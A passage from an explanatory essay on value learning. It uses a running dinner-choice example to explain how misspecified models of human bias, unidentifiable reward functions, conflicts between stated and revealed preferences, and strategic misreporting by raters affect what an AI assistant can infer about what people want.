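A roughly correct model may be enough. Chan and colleagues found that an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. If Ana's assistant thinks tiredness shifts her choice by 1 unit instead of 2, it gives taste first a probability of 67% after her original four dinners. If it thinks the shift is 3 units, it gives 34%. Both are closer to the correct 45% than the 88% it gets by ignoring tiredness. However, Chan and colleagues' results come from simulations, and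 an observer still needs a precise model of a person's bias to learn more from her than from a rational person.

### How wrong the human model can be

A model of a person can also be wrong about things other than biases, such as what the person knows. The machine learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a cafe without knowing that it has closed. Her choice is reasonable given what she knows, but a system that assumes she knew it was closed will wrongly infer that she wanted a walk.

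Long-term plans cause a similar problem. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks will predict her behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. A model that includes her real goal could be right every day, but a small mistake about how she pursues it could make its predictions slightly worse than the first model's. A developer who selected the model with the best predictions would then choose the one that is completely wrong about what she wants. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, that model would predict that she would keep doing the boring task.

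Steinhardt and Evans also ran the inference for someone who has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a model that allowed only for random noise gave a very high probability that she didn't care about finishing. When she finished on the ninth day, the model attributed all her behaviour to noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned almost to its starting point. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never gave a high probability that she didn't care. A designer who isn't sure which bias is at work can therefore include several, and the system's uncertainty about them will keep it from reaching strong conclusions about values too early.

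A model that predicts people's behaviour better doesn't always infer their values better, even in a short task. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) used data from 60 people who crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some of which were safe and some of which lost them points. Some participants only had to score points, while others also had to show a learner which colours were safe. A model of deliberate teaching predicted the teachers' moves better than a model of ordinary point-scoring. But a robot using the teaching model was no better at working out the safe colours when it watched the teachers, and it was significantly worse when it watched people who weren't trying to teach. It was therefore safer to assume that people were just pursuing their own goal. One reason seems to be that people vary, since the teaching model better described only 70% of those asked to teach.

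Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much errors in a model of human behaviour can affect the values inferred with it. They first showed that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal, even an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred values. But the proof relies on a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the system observed, which is unlikely in practice.

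Their second result limits the damage under an extra condition:

average squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2 / c) × average difference between the model and the behaviour

The difference here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The number c is larger when behaviour distinguishes more sharply between reward functions. The condition, called strong log-concavity, roughly requires people to respond consistently to rewards. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this harmless-sounding condition.

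The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. A system built on the assumption that they flew near-optimally therefore inferred the wrong landing target. Its error shrank as the researchers made its human model more like the real players, which supports working on better human models. But the researchers could measure that error only because they knew where the pad was, and nobody has a similar record of Ana's values to check against.

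The bound also averages over the situations people usually encounter, so a model can satisfy it and still be badly wrong about a rare situation. Hong and colleagues warn that some environments amplify small errors in the inferred values.

### Signs of a wrong human model

A designer can't compare the assistant's estimate with Ana's true values, but one sign that the human model is wrong is high confidence combined with poor predictions in new settings. After Ana's thirty tired evenings, the assistant that ignores tiredness is almost certain that she puts taste first. Its model also seems accurate, because it predicts that she will order pizza 73% of the time and she does. Over ten rested evenings on holiday, the assistant expects her to order about seven pizzas, but she orders three. Under its model, the chance of seeing so few is about 0.5%.

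The assistant stays almost as confident, since the odds for "taste first" fall only from 1,200,000:1 to 22,000:1. Both candidates share the same faulty model of the human, so comparing them can't reveal the fault. The designer has to check the predictions separately, in conditions unlike those the assistant learned from, such as a holiday or a new menu.

Another warning sign is that the inferred values change with circumstances that shouldn't affect them, such as the time of day or the wording of a question. If the assistant analyses Ana's tired and rested evenings separately, the tired ones point overwhelmingly to taste first, while the ten rested ones give odds of 55 to 1 for health first. The assistant should be just as suspicious if she seems to value health when the app offers a "light dinner" and taste when it offers the same salad by name. Such a shift shows that one fixed reward function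 plus random noise leaves out something important. It doesn't show which estimate is right, and Ana may really want different things at different times, so the assistant should ask her before relying on either.

A wrong model can also produce no warning signs. Suppose Ana puts health first, but tiredness pushes her towards pizza by 2 units. On tired evenings, she orders pizza exactly as often as she would if she put taste first and tiredness didn't affect her, so no number of those evenings can show which is true. Similarly, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Observation to Intervention* that people who misperceive outcomes in a fixed way can act exactly like an unbiased person in a different environment.

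## Recognising what behaviour alone cannot settle

On rested evenings Ana mostly orders salad, which counts against the idea that she puts taste first. But two accounts of her tired evenings still fit. On the mistake account, she always puts health first, but tiredness shifts her judgement by 2 units towards pizza, so she chooses as if salad were worth 1 − 2 = −1 relative to pizza. On the comfort account, a hot pizza after a hard day really is worth 1 more to her than salad, so she makes no mistake. With β = 1, both accounts predict salad on 73.1% of rested evenings and pizza on 73.1% of tired ones, so no number of orders can show which is right.

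The right help depends on which explanation is true. If tiredness misleads Ana, each pizza leaves her 1 unit worse off than a salad would, and the assistant should steer her towards salad. If pizza comforts her when she is tired, she is 1 unit worse off with the salad. Her orders also fit any split of the 2 units between a mistake and a real change in what she values. If the split is even, she values both meals equally when tired, and the assistant can order either.

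### Splitting behaviour into values and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann turned this problem into a general argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skills, habits and biases, so a human model is a guess about the planner. Noisy rationality is one planner, and noisy rationality with a push towards pizza on tired evenings is another. They also assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so a shortage of data can't be the problem.

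Their first result is that any reward function fits any behaviour, given the right planner. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces what Ana actually does. This planner predicts her orders perfectly whether the reward function strongly favours anchovies or penalises all food.

The assistant's calculations depend on the planner in the same way:

P(choices | R) = sum over all planners of P(choices | R, planner) × P(planner)

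Under taste first, Ana's original four dinners had a probability of 0.105 with a planner that ignored tiredness and 0.23 with one that included it. Without a prior over planners, the assistant can't calculate the left-hand side. When two combinations of planner and reward function predict the same choices, evidence never changes the odds the designer set between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how badly a machine could do if the observer can't exclude any reward function. They measure this by regret, which is the gap between the best result available and the result a policy achieves, judged by the person's true reward function. For every policy the machine might follow, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

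This follows from comparing the reward function that allows the largest regret with its reversal, which makes the best outcome the worst. A policy's regrets under the two always add up to the maximum, so at least one of them is half the maximum or more. For example, suppose the assistant is choosing between salad and another dinner for Ana, and knows only that one is worth 1 more to her than the other. Always ordering salad risks a regret of 1. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 0.5 whichever she prefers, and no strategy guarantees less.

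The bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't predict that a real system would do this badly. A designer who considers some reward functions far more probable than others can expect better results, but needs a source for those probabilities.

### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

Scientists also face many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. They then build three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour that are about as simple as any explanation can be. Applied to Ana, they look like this:

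| What Ana values | How she chooses | What an assistant would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because every outcome is worth zero | She follows a fixed script, whatever she values | Any dinner is as good as any other |
| Doing whatever she actually does | She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | She never makes mistakes, so it should copy her |
| Avoiding whatever she actually does | She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | All her choices are mistakes, so it should do anything else |

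A programmer can turn a description of Ana's behaviour into any of these explanations by adding a few short instructions, such as "pick the highest" or "reverse the sign". Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the description. This depends on the programming language, since somebody could invent one in which a single character stands for the true explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which the added instructions are short.

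More elaborate versions of the razor don't seem to help. Penalising programs that run slowly leaves much the same problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out all three explanations, but it would allow mixtures of them, such as one in which Ana follows a script at lunch and values whatever she does at dinner.

A sensible explanation of someone's behaviour also has a reversed version that predicts the same choices. Suppose that on rested evenings salad is worth 1 more to Ana than pizza, and β = 1. Now reverse her values, so that salad is worth 1 less, and set β = −1, so that she chooses worse options more often. The formula multiplies β by the difference in value, and −1 × −1 = 1, so it still gives salad a 73.1% chance. The reversed explanation needs only a couple of extra minus signs, but an assistant that believed it would try to keep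 Ana away from everything she likes.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. A full account of someone's biases has to give the size of each bias in every situation and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People have also studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for separating values from mistakes.

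This part of the argument is weaker, because even a long sensible explanation may be no longer than the shortest program that reproduces the person's behaviour. If Ana's brain contains something like separate goals and planning machinery, the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour might use them too. The absurd explanations would then have to include the sensible one to reproduce what she does, so they would be no simpler.

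This objection doesn't rule out the mirror image, which is always about as simple as the original. But a designer can exclude it by assuming that β is positive, which means that people choose what is good for them more often than what is bad for them. Hardly anyone would dispute that. So the designer does need an assumption about which behaviour counts as a mistake, and observation alone can't supply it. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. It is less clear how much the designer has to assume, because a positive β rules out the mirror image but doesn't settle how to interpret Ana's behaviour on tired evenings.

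### Predicting people and improving on them

Christiano reached a similar conclusion from what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what they would do after any sequence of observations. For Ana, the table would list what she would order from every menu and how she would answer every question. Christiano thinks even this version of the problem remains wide open.

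The difficulty arises when an assistant is supposed to make better choices than the person it helps. If it only has to order what Ana would have ordered, it can look up the answer, and every explanation that fits her behaviour will give that same answer. To improve on her choices, it has to reject some of them, and its model of her mistakes determines which ones. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

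Better predictions don't supply an error model. Even a perfectly accurate model of Ana only predicts that she will choose the pizza, without showing whether she would be better off with something else. Asking what the brain is built to optimise doesn't help much either. Christiano suspects that the most principled answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what people want an assistant to pursue for them.

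He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains where people act almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that these models would work for designing a city or running a company.

### The assumptions people already share

Yet people work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Most people would say that being drunk impairs judgment, and Ana's friends may well think the same about being tired. The argument about planners applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions.

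They give an example from poker. Alice has a hand that loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and Bob has been playing confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and think he is unlikely to have both tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, take his confidence as a sign that he has them, and hope to flatter him by letting him win. Her call fits both explanations, even though she wants to win the hand in the first and lose it in the second.

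Watching how Alice responds when Bob flirts with her, or hearing what she tells her closest friends, can help us tell whether she wants Bob or money. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong argues that this works only because we already assume a lot about how people in love behave. An agent could want Bob and still act like a money-lover in every situation, though it wouldn't match our idea of a human being.

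Armstrong proposes extracting the assumptions that people already use to interpret one another and building them into the machine. He describes value learning as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". With these assumptions, the machine can learn anyone's values, whereas learning Ana's values directly would not help it learn anyone else's.

Readers of the essay raised two good objections. The first is that a friend's judgment that Ana slipped is also behaviour, open to as many explanations as Ana's own behaviour, so extracting people's assumptions is no easier than extracting their values. The second is that people misjudge one another. If you think Alice wants money but would change your mind after learning more, a machine that copies your present judgment also copies your mistake.

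Armstrong agreed that extracting the assumptions is no easier, but he didn't think it was impossible. He proposed looking inside the person. He and Mindermann wrote two short poker programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Both programs call in the hand above, but their code reveals different motives.

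This gets round the impossibility result, which concerns only outward behaviour. But we can read the code because a programmer labelled one of its variables as the chance of winning, and brains have no such labels. Armstrong suggests looking for people's mental models of a situation and the outcomes they mark as better or worse within those models. He acknowledges that treating those marks as the person's values is another normative assumption. One critic added that a brain also models other people, so a researcher would have to distinguish what Ana likes from what she thinks her friend likes. Armstrong conceded that the neuroscience this requires is mostly science fiction for now.

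Written language may be a more practical source. People have written a lot about temptation, regret and bad decisions, and a language model trained on that writing can apply the same judgments to new cases. Horter and colleagues relied on this when they used a language model to detect biased ratings. But the same argument applies to text. If Ana says she wishes she hadn't ordered the pizza, her remark is one more entry in Christiano's table, and someone following a script could say it too. The designer can treat it as evidence of a mistake only by assuming that people usually mean such remarks and are usually right.

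Using the text is a good way to reduce the number of normative assumptions, though it would be circular to use it to replace them. The designer can make one broad assumption, that people's everyday judgments of one another's mistakes are roughly correct, instead of a separate assumption about each bias.

The broad assumption has its own problems. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A language model may also absorb prejudices. If most food writing describes salad as a virtue and pizza as a lapse, the assistant may treat Ana's pizza as a mistake before it has any information about her.

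### What remains unclear when the human model is right

Even if the designer's model of the human is correct, many reward functions may still fit the person's behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows when this matters.

The ambiguity about which reward function explains a person's behaviour doesn't matter if she is noisily rational and the machine acts in the same environment in which it observed her, because all the reward functions that fit her behaviour then rank every possible policy in the same order. If she always chose optimally, those reward functions would be guaranteed to share only the best policies, not the ranking of the rest. Ana's occasional lapses therefore help the assistant. If she ordered salad every time, it couldn't tell whether she would prefer soup or pizza when the salad ran out.

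The guarantee disappears if the environment changes even slightly. Suppose half of Ana's deliveries arrive hot and half arrive cold, and her choices show that a delivery is worth 0.5 to her on average, the same as a sandwich from the fridge. Her choices don't show how much hot and cold food are each worth to her. Hot food might be worth 1 and cold food 0, or the reverse, or 1,000 and −999. If 51% of deliveries now arrive hot, the average in these three cases becomes 0.51, 0.49 or about 20, so her past choices no longer show whether the assistant should order or suggest the sandwich.

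Skalse and Abate proved that after any change in the consequences of actions, reward functions that fit the old behaviour can disagree as much as any two reward functions can. The designer can use a prior to dismiss the stranger ones as implausible, but Ana's orders don't rule them out. Watching her under both delivery conditions would also help narrow the possibilities.

The same paper shows that a machine that assumes noisy rationality will still find the best policy, even if that assumption is wrong, as long as the person chooses the best action more often than any other in every situation. If only β is wrong, the machine will rank all the policies correctly. Ana meets the condition about best actions on the comfort account but not on the mistake account, because on tired evenings she orders pizza 73.1% of the time although salad is better for her. The designer can't check whether she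 meets that condition without already knowing which account is true.

Knowing exactly how someone is biased may not be enough either. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe a person, here called Beth, who discounts hyperbolically and is thinking of joining a gym. She values buying a membership at −1, exercising at −16 and the benefits that follow at 30. At home, she divides the value of exercising by two because it comes later, and the value of the benefits by three because they come later still. The whole plan is then worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she buys the membership. At the gym, she no longer discounts the exercise and only halves the benefits, so exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1 and she would rather go home.

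Someone with very different values from Beth's could behave exactly as she does. Suppose Carol enjoys buying the membership, which is worth 1 to her, but dislikes exercising, which is worth −1 and brings her no benefits. Beth also values buying at 1 and, once at the gym, exercising at −1. If neither foresees a change of mind and both choose noisily with β = 1, each buys the membership 73.1% of the time and then exercises 26.9% of the time. An assistant that gives later rewards their full value should encourage Beth to exercise, because the whole plan is worth 13 to her. It should leave Carol alone, because she does best by buying the membership and going home.

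Skalse and Abate proved that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every environment where the task has a fixed maximum length, if the machine discounts the next step differently from the person. An observer can still tell Beth from Carol by changing the environment. If the benefits of exercise came immediately, Beth would usually stay at the gym and Carol would still usually leave.

### Intervening instead of watching

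Biechy and colleagues studied what an observer can learn by changing a user's results. In their model, the user repeatedly picks from several options with unknown success rates, and the observer sees the picks but not how they turn out.

Watching someone's choices alone provably can't reveal a fixed misperception. For example, if Ana overlooks half of her good meals everywhere, she chooses like an accurate diner in a town where every restaurant is good half as often. In simulations, standard classifiers did no better than chance at telling such users from unbiased ones, even after 800 choices. A simulated observer that also saw the results of those choices did learn to tell them apart.

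Confirmation bias, by contrast, gets stronger as the user becomes more confident. She tends to mistake failures for successes when she already believes in an option, and may stay with a poor one forever. In one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 picks.

The observer can detect biased users by making the favoured option fail repeatedly, because an unbiased user abandons it while a biased user keeps choosing it. When the observer also forced the user to keep picking the option, the two types behaved very differently after 16 rounds. When users could pick freely, this took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user suffered only 9.6 forced failures on average instead of 16.1.

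The test doesn't work for every bias. If Ana overlooks half of her good meals but always notices bad ones, a run of forced failures looks the same to her as it does to an accurate diner, so her response can't distinguish her from one. Biechy and colleagues did not run experiments on people. They point out that 16 failures in a row could make users give up on a real system, and say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited.

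Interventions can reveal more than observation alone, but the designer still needs normative assumptions to interpret the results. The argument about planners applies to all of Christiano's table, which already includes Ana's response to every intervention. A diner who goes back after 16 bad meals may be biased, or she may be fond of the owner. Biechy and colleagues can draw a firm conclusion because their model allows only biased and unbiased users, but they acknowledge that real choices may also reflect habits, attitudes to risk or changing goals.

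A gentler intervention would be to let Ana order dinner at noon, when she is rested. If she chooses salad for an evening she expects to be tiring, this supports the mistake account, provided the designer trusts her judgment at noon more than at eight. But at noon she may underestimate how much the pizza would comfort her.

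## Combining what people say with what they do

So far the assistant's calculations have used only Ana's orders, but she has also said that she wants to eat healthily. The assistant can handle that remark as it handles her orders, by working out how probable it is under each account of her values.

### A statement with an error rate

Suppose 90% of people who put health first say they want to eat healthily, and 60% of people who put taste first say so too, because it is a respectable thing to say. Ana is then 1.5 times as likely to say it if she puts health first as if she puts taste first. From her four dinners, after allowing for tiredness, the assistant estimated a 45% probability that she puts taste first, or odds of 0.81 to 1. Dividing the odds by 1.5 to account for her remark gives 0.54 to 1, which lowers the probability to 35%. If both groups said it equally often, her remark would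 not change the estimate, even if she meant it sincerely.

A less flattering answer would be more informative. On the same figures, 10% of health-first people and 40% of taste-first people don't say they want to eat healthily. If Ana didn't say it either, the odds that she puts taste first would rise fourfold, making the probability just over 76%.

If Ana repeats the remark, the assistant learns hardly anything new, because somebody who says it to seem sensible will say it every time. If the assistant treated each of ten remarks as new evidence, the probability that she puts taste first would fall to 1.4%, which is too low.

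The 90% and 60% are part of a human model, and nobody can measure them directly without already knowing what people value. A designer can partly estimate them by comparing what people say in public with what they say anonymously. The rest is assumption, but it can help the assistant choose between the mistake account and the comfort account, which Ana's orders can't do. If she says the next morning that she wishes she had ordered the salad, and the designer thinks this remark is three times as likely after a mistake as after a comforting pizza, the odds for the mistake account triple. The factor of three is a normative assumption, but stating it as a number lets other people see it and argue with it.

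### Instructions against past choices

People who give a task to an AI agent can describe what they want or show it their past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two approaches in an online experiment with 267 people.

In Ellis and Huang's experiment, each person chose between two lotteries 13 times. With those choices still in view, they then spent at least a minute writing instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. Each person had two Claude Opus 4.5 agents, one that received only the 13 earlier choices and one that received only the instructions. Either agent's decisions could determine the person's bonus, so people had a reason to write good instructions and no reason to lie.

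The agent with the choices correctly predicted 74% of the new ones, compared with 71% for the agent with the instructions and 65% for an agent that had no information about the person. Two difficult earlier choices were enough to match the instructions, but two easy ones, where one lottery was plainly better, raised accuracy only to 68%.

The main problem seems to be that people find it hard to put their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, the resulting agent predicted 73% of the new choices, a rate statistically indistinguishable from that of the agent that saw the choices themselves. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as people's. Claude also wrote far more about expected value, while people tended to write about the highest prize or the chance of winning.

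Individual results varied a lot around these averages. The agent given choices did better for 46% of people and the agent given instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. The gap was largest among people who broke a standard rule of rational choice. For example, someone might prefer a smaller prize for certain to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair divides both chances by four, so on the standard theory their preference shouldn't change. Each such inconsistency went with a drop in accuracy of about four points for the agent given instructions and under three for the agent given choices. The two agents did about equally well for people with no such inconsistencies.

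People were also poor judges of which agent would suit them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the one that predicted them better, which is not significantly more than chance. So asking Ana won't settle whether her assistant should go by her words or her orders.

But all these comparisons counted an agent as right if it picked what the person later picked, so the study measures prediction, not whether the person was well served. If someone makes the same mistake in both rounds, an agent that copies it scores better. This matters most for the people with inconsistent choices, who may really prefer certainty or may be confused by small probabilities, because the score doesn't distinguish between the two. By the same standard, an agent that had watched Ana's tired evenings and ordered pizza on the next one would score very well. Ana's case is difficult because impatience or a wish to look good can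 make what people say differ from what they choose, and Ellis and Huang leave such cases for future work.

Ellis and Huang also gave an agent both kinds of evidence and looked at cases where the two favoured different lotteries. Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these cases, and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Ellis and Huang suggest that the difference reflects Anthropic's use of a constitution, but the models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause. Whatever the cause, both models already weigh what people say against what they do, and their developers may never have chosen how much weight each gets.

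### What engagement leaves out

Social media companies have relied heavily on users' behaviour. They rank posts by how likely a user is to click, reply or linger, on the assumption that people engage with what they want to see.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may have loved them, or may have eaten them without thinking and now hope the host moves the bowl. A well-meaning host who always refills the bowl can make things worse, though refilling a bowl of salad is safe.

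In their model, each post may or may not appeal to a user's impulsive side. If it does, she goes straight on to the next post. If it doesn't, her reflective side decides whether to stay, and it leaves once she has had enough. Suppose each post she wants is worth 1.5 to her and costs 1 in time she could have spent elsewhere, while a post she scrolls through after losing interest costs 1 and is worth nothing. Three versions of the feed then compare as follows, on average:

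| Feed | Posts she wants | Extra posts | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with nothing that tempts her | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Two-thirds of posts tempt her onwards | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

In both new versions, the company sees her sessions grow from four posts to six, though one version leaves her better off and the other wipes out her benefit. If three-quarters of posts tempted her, she would scroll through three extra posts and lose 1 overall. A user who foresees that loss stops visiting. The company's figures would therefore improve steadily until she left, which is how Kleinberg and colleagues explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

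The model treats the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones. This is another normative assumption, which the paper states openly, and it doesn't imply that every tempting post is harmful.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied 806 Twitter users. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

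Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the most recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), so for most content, engagement was at least as good a guide as recency. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those tweets were much angrier than the recent political ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm, so judging by time spent, the company would have concluded that users preferred it.

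Milli and colleagues then sorted the same tweets by what users said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People given time to think will therefore ask for some of what looks like a fault in the algorithm. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to rearrange, half of them picked for engagement, so a feed with more tweets to choose from might turn out differently. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without narrowing the range of views.

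A smaller study, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), found a starker gap. Young adults had a minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would, then divided ten coins among similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave far more coins to reliable sources, but had not engaged with them more. Twenty of them then built a news feed from 15 posts. Their feeds resembled a ranking of those posts by total engagement even less than random feeds did. Since random feeds are unrelated to engagement, these participants must have been ranking popular posts lower.

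That result is weaker evidence about ordinary users than it seems. Kim and colleagues deliberately excluded people who showed no gap between their coins and their clicks. Participants also built the feed for an invented character, such as a young conservative or an activist, rather than for themselves. The engagement ranking came from the general public, so the study compared one person's idea of a good feed for somebody else with what many people clicked on. Building a feed for somebody else may also explain why these feeds kept a mix of political views when Milli and colleagues' did not, since people may be more broad-minded on another person's behalf.

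### How much weight each deserves

The lottery study supports relying on choices, while the feed studies support relying on statements, at least for political news. These findings are compatible because the settings differ. A lottery doesn't make people keep choosing after they have stopped wanting to, and few people are embarrassed about their attitude to risk. On Twitter, however, a user can react to an infuriating post before she has decided whether she wants to see it.

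Ana's evidence shows why no fixed weighting of speech against behaviour will work. Her remark about healthy eating divides the odds that she puts taste first by 1.5. A pizza on a tired evening multiplies them by 1.3, so the remark outweighs one such pizza but not two. A pizza on a rested evening multiplies them by 2.7, which easily outweighs the remark. A salad on a tired evening divides them by 5.7, more than four independent remarks would. Always trusting behaviour over speech would therefore give the tired pizzas too much weight, and always trusting speech over behaviour would give the salad too little.

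Choices deserve more weight when the person knows the options well, feels the consequences soon and would have chosen differently if her values were different. They also deserve more weight when a preference is hard to describe, like a taste in music or an attitude to risk. They deserve less when something pushes everybody toward the same choice, such as fatigue or a video that plays automatically.

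Statements are most useful when choices can't provide the information. Ana's orders don't show which of them she regrets, and she shouldn't have to order nuts for a system to learn that she is allergic to them. If 95% of people with an allergy mention it and 1% of other people claim to have one, a single mention multiplies the odds that the person has the allergy by 95. People gain little respect by inventing an allergy, so that remark is far better evidence than the one about healthy eating. The reliability of an answer also depends on the question. "Do you want more posts like this one?" is about something in front of the user, whereas she may answer a question about her ideal feed by describing the person she would like to be.

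All of this assumes that people aren't choosing their words, or their clicks, for the effect they will have on the system.

### Why averages reward exaggeration

Once people know that a system learns from their behaviour, they have a reason to change it to influence what the system learns. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a listener who wants calm music while working, on a service that profits from long sessions. Suppose she stays for 30 minutes when the service plays her favourite but distracting singer, and for 10 minutes when it plays calm music. If she always accepts the calm music, she has to refuse the singer more than two-thirds of the time before calm music becomes more profitable for the service.

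Each time a listener refuses, she gives up something she would have enjoyed, so refusing is worthwhile only if she cares enough about future sessions. Less patient listeners end up with the singer. In Shirali's model, an extra button that signals disinterest makes correction much less of a sacrifice, even though pressing it is a small nuisance with no benefit of its own. The nuisance makes the signal more credible than one that takes no effort.

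That listener misleads the service to get what she really wants, and nobody else suffers. Misreporting becomes a problem when many people's feedback shapes one system. Suppose three flatmates share a curry and want its spiciness, on a scale from 0 to 10, to be 2, 5 and 6. The average is 4.3. If the person who wants 6 says 10, the average rises to 5.7, much closer to what she wants. If the flatmates use the median, the middle value, she can't gain by misreporting. The median is 5 whether she says 6 or 10, and saying anything below 5 would move it further from what she wants.

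Raters who compare a language model's answers can exaggerate too, even though they never state a number. Under the usual formula, if a rater picks answer A over answer B 95% of the time when their honest rate would be 73%, the estimated gap between the answers is 3 instead of 1.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which exaggeration hurts the group. In a version of the example about dinner, Dan cares only about how healthy a dish is and Eve only about how spicy it is. A curry scores 0.5 for both health and spice, so it is worth 0.5 to each of them, a total of 1. A plain salad scores 0.75 for health and 0 for spice, so its total is 0.75, all of it to Dan. A system that maximises the total should choose the curry.

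Now Dan pretends to dislike spice as much as he likes health. His apparent value for the curry drops to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so its apparent total is 0.5, and the salad wins with 0.75. Dan gains 0.25 and Eve loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case a single dishonest rater can ruin the result almost completely by claiming a strong preference about a feature nobody really cares about.

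A method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by lying. In the worst case, any strategyproof method provably achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit for k raters, so ten raters might get only a tenth of what they could have had. The reason goes back to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections. It shows that if a voting rule doesn't use chance and has three or more possible winners, either one voter dictates the outcome or somebody can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly.

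The theorem applies to AI training because pooling raters' comparisons amounts to holding an election. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews work showing that standard preference training behaves like the Borda count, in which an option earns a point for each rival a voter ranks below it. A voter whose favourite is A, with B a close second, can help A by ranking B last.

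Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case by adding assumptions. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature and plans cautiously around the remaining uncertainty. The most a rater can gain by lying then shrinks as the system collects more comparisons. But the proof assumes the system can adjust each feature independently, for example by making a dish spicier without making it less healthy, and Dan and Eve's menu doesn't allow that. A median also ignores how strongly a minority feels, so if nine raters don't care about nuts and one is allergic, the median weight on nuts is zero.

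### Paying for honest answers

Another remedy, used by economists, is to pay people in a way that makes lying unprofitable. Suppose a power company needs one household to turn down its heating for an evening. One household would need at least $3 to make up for the discomfort, and another would need $5. If the company pays whatever the chosen household asks for, the first household should ask for just under $5. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, the company instead pays the chosen household what its participation saves everybody else, which here is $5. The first household would still get $5 if it asked for $4, and would miss out on a $2 gain if it asked for $6, so it may as well say $3.

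Few people could put a price on a cold living room, but most could say which of two evenings they would mind less. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) therefore infer each household's costs from such comparisons and use the estimates to calculate payments. They prove that the most a household can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions. In a simulated electricity market with 1,000 questions per household, the dishonest strategies they tried gained at most 0.03, compared with 0.22 when the company paid the estimated costs directly.

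The proof requires that people value outcomes in money, so that a payment can make up for any discomfort. Their costs must stay fixed and be a weighted sum of features that the company already knows, and they must choose according to the noisy formula from earlier sections, with a known β. Landolt and colleagues tested the scheme only on simulated households, and they point out that the organiser can pay out more in VCG payments than it takes in.

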